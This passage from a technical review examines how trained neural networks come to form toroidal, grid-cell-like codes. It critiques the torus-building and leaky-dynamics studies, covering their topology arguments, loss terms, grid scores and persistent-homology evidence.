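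In that model, equal steps are a constraint and resting states are a training target, while the hexagonal pattern is an outcome. The paper reports that the topology of the learned patterns matches its theory, but testing those patterns can't by itself establish that the states would persist in a long free run. Equal steps specify much less about the final tuning than the softmax targets do, but they still constrain the network's internal states, and a network can give correct positions without satisfying that constraint.

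### Building in the torus

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, reverse the experiment by starting with a torus and asking whether hexagonal units follow from it. Their principle is that the mathematical structure of a task constrains the topology of the states that represent it. Tracking position requires movements that can be combined in any order with the same result, which leads to a torus by the same kind of argument as above.

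They give a second argument from distances. If a surface has no edge, the Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates its total curvature to its topology:

∫K dA = 2πχ

Here K is the curvature at each point and χ is the Euler characteristic, which is computed from the Betti numbers as b₀ − b₁ + b₂. A faithful map of a flat floor has K = 0 everywhere, so χ must be zero. A sphere is ruled out because it has χ = 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, while a torus has χ = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The only other closed surface with χ = 0 is the Klein bottle, which has no consistent left and right.

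The argument for a torus depends heavily on the assumption that the code has no edge. A flat, bounded square sheet could represent a square room perfectly well, but the assumption excludes it because it has an edge. The researchers state explicitly that their conclusion concerns an effectively boundless code, not the room itself. Their argument explains why a flat code without edges would be a torus, but not why a network trained in one room should learn a code without edges.

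Their main network has no memory. It converts a position directly into a point on a torus in four dimensions, then passes that point through several layers to 32 non-negative output units. The loss has a term for equal steps, which gives most weight to nearby positions, and a term that controls the size of the torus:

s = 1 − ‖average state‖²

Every state has length 1, so s is small if the states are bunched together and larger if they are spread out.

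Persistent homology found a torus in the output activity, which mainly confirms that the later layers preserved the shape the researchers had put in. The more informative result is that the units formed hexagonal patterns only when the torus was of intermediate size. The patterns became more square when the torus was large and diffuse when it was small.

A torus and equal steps therefore do not guarantee hexagons. This fits the calculation above, in which squares and hexagons meet the condition equally well for very short steps. Some other factor must determine which pattern appears, and the researchers leave open what it is.

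The size of the torus may also explain one of the loss terms in the self-supervised models. *The Principle of Isomorphism* compares its size control with this term, −‖average state‖², which differs from s only by a constant. With the term, the network formed clear hexagons. Without any size control, its patterns were more square and unevenly spaced. Minimising the term makes s smaller, so it must pull the states together, although the paper describes it as spreading them out. Pulling them together agrees with the results, because the square patterns belong to large tori.

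The researchers then added a recurrent network. The first network places the starting position on the torus, and the recurrent network updates the state as the agent moves. Hexagonal patterns appeared without any control of the size, perhaps because repeated updates favour a suitable size. The published evidence for this version consists of firing maps. The researchers constrained the starting states to a torus, but whether the recurrent network keeps its states on a torus, or would hold them there without movement, is untested.

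### A small leak

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, returned to the softmax targets and changed the network's dynamics instead. Their network is the same size as that of Sorscher and colleagues, but each unit keeps part of its previous activity:

r_(t+1) = (1 − α)r_t + α[W r_t + W_in v_t]₊

Here v_t is the velocity. When α = 1, the leak term disappears and the equation is that of the ordinary network. A smaller α makes the activity change more slowly.

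The results are averages over five trained networks for each setting. The grid score is the average correlation of a map with itself after turns of 60° and 120°, minus the average after turns of 30°, 90° and 150°. The ordinary network scored 0.334. Leaky networks scored lower for α up to 0.6 and higher for α between 0.6 and 1. With weak noise in the velocity input, the best scores were around 0.5, at α between 0.90 and 0.95. The leaky network was also a little more accurate. On a set of example paths of 20 steps, the average position error was 5.05 cm with α = 0.95 and 5.50 cm without the leak.

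The leak can't create a torus on its own. At a fixed point with no velocity, r = (1 − α)r + α[Wr]₊, which simplifies to r = [Wr]₊ for any α. The same weights therefore have exactly the same resting states with or without the leak. What changes is how nearby states behave. An eigenvalue λ of the ordinary network becomes

1 − α + αλ

The leak leaves an eigenvalue of 1 unchanged, so a direction that stores position still stores it. With α = 0.95, an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 0.05, and one of −0.9 becomes about −0.81. The leak damps activity that flips sign from one step to the next but has little other direct effect, so most of the improvement in grid scores must come from the different weights that training finds.

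Zhang and colleagues plotted the networks' activity along three pairs of axes, as Sorscher and colleagues had done with slow points. The leaky network showed a clear ring in all three projections, but the ordinary one did so only in the first. Sorscher and colleagues had found all three rings in an ordinary network, so the leak isn't necessary. The width of the targets might explain why the two ordinary networks differed. Zhang and colleagues used a width of 20 cm, which by the theory should give waves about 130 cm apart and leave room for only two or three tiles in the arena.

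They also applied persistent homology and found that loops and cavities lasted longer in the leaky network. They averaged the units' activity in each small patch of the arena, kept the central region and reduced the data to seven dimensions. The analysis therefore describes rate maps under velocity input, not states that persist without it. The summary measure is also hard to interpret because it averages the lifetimes of the three longest-lived features of each kind, although a torus has only two loops and one cavity. Longer-lived noise would also raise the average.

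Training produced the torus in this study, but the wavelength again came from the targets. The leak doesn't move the resting states, so its contribution after training can be tested simply by setting α to 1 in a trained leaky network, keeping the weights fixed, and running the network with zero velocity. For instance, an eigenvalue of −1.05 is unstable without the leak but becomes about −0.95 with it. If the states leave the torus only when the leak is removed, this kind of damping makes the torus attracting.
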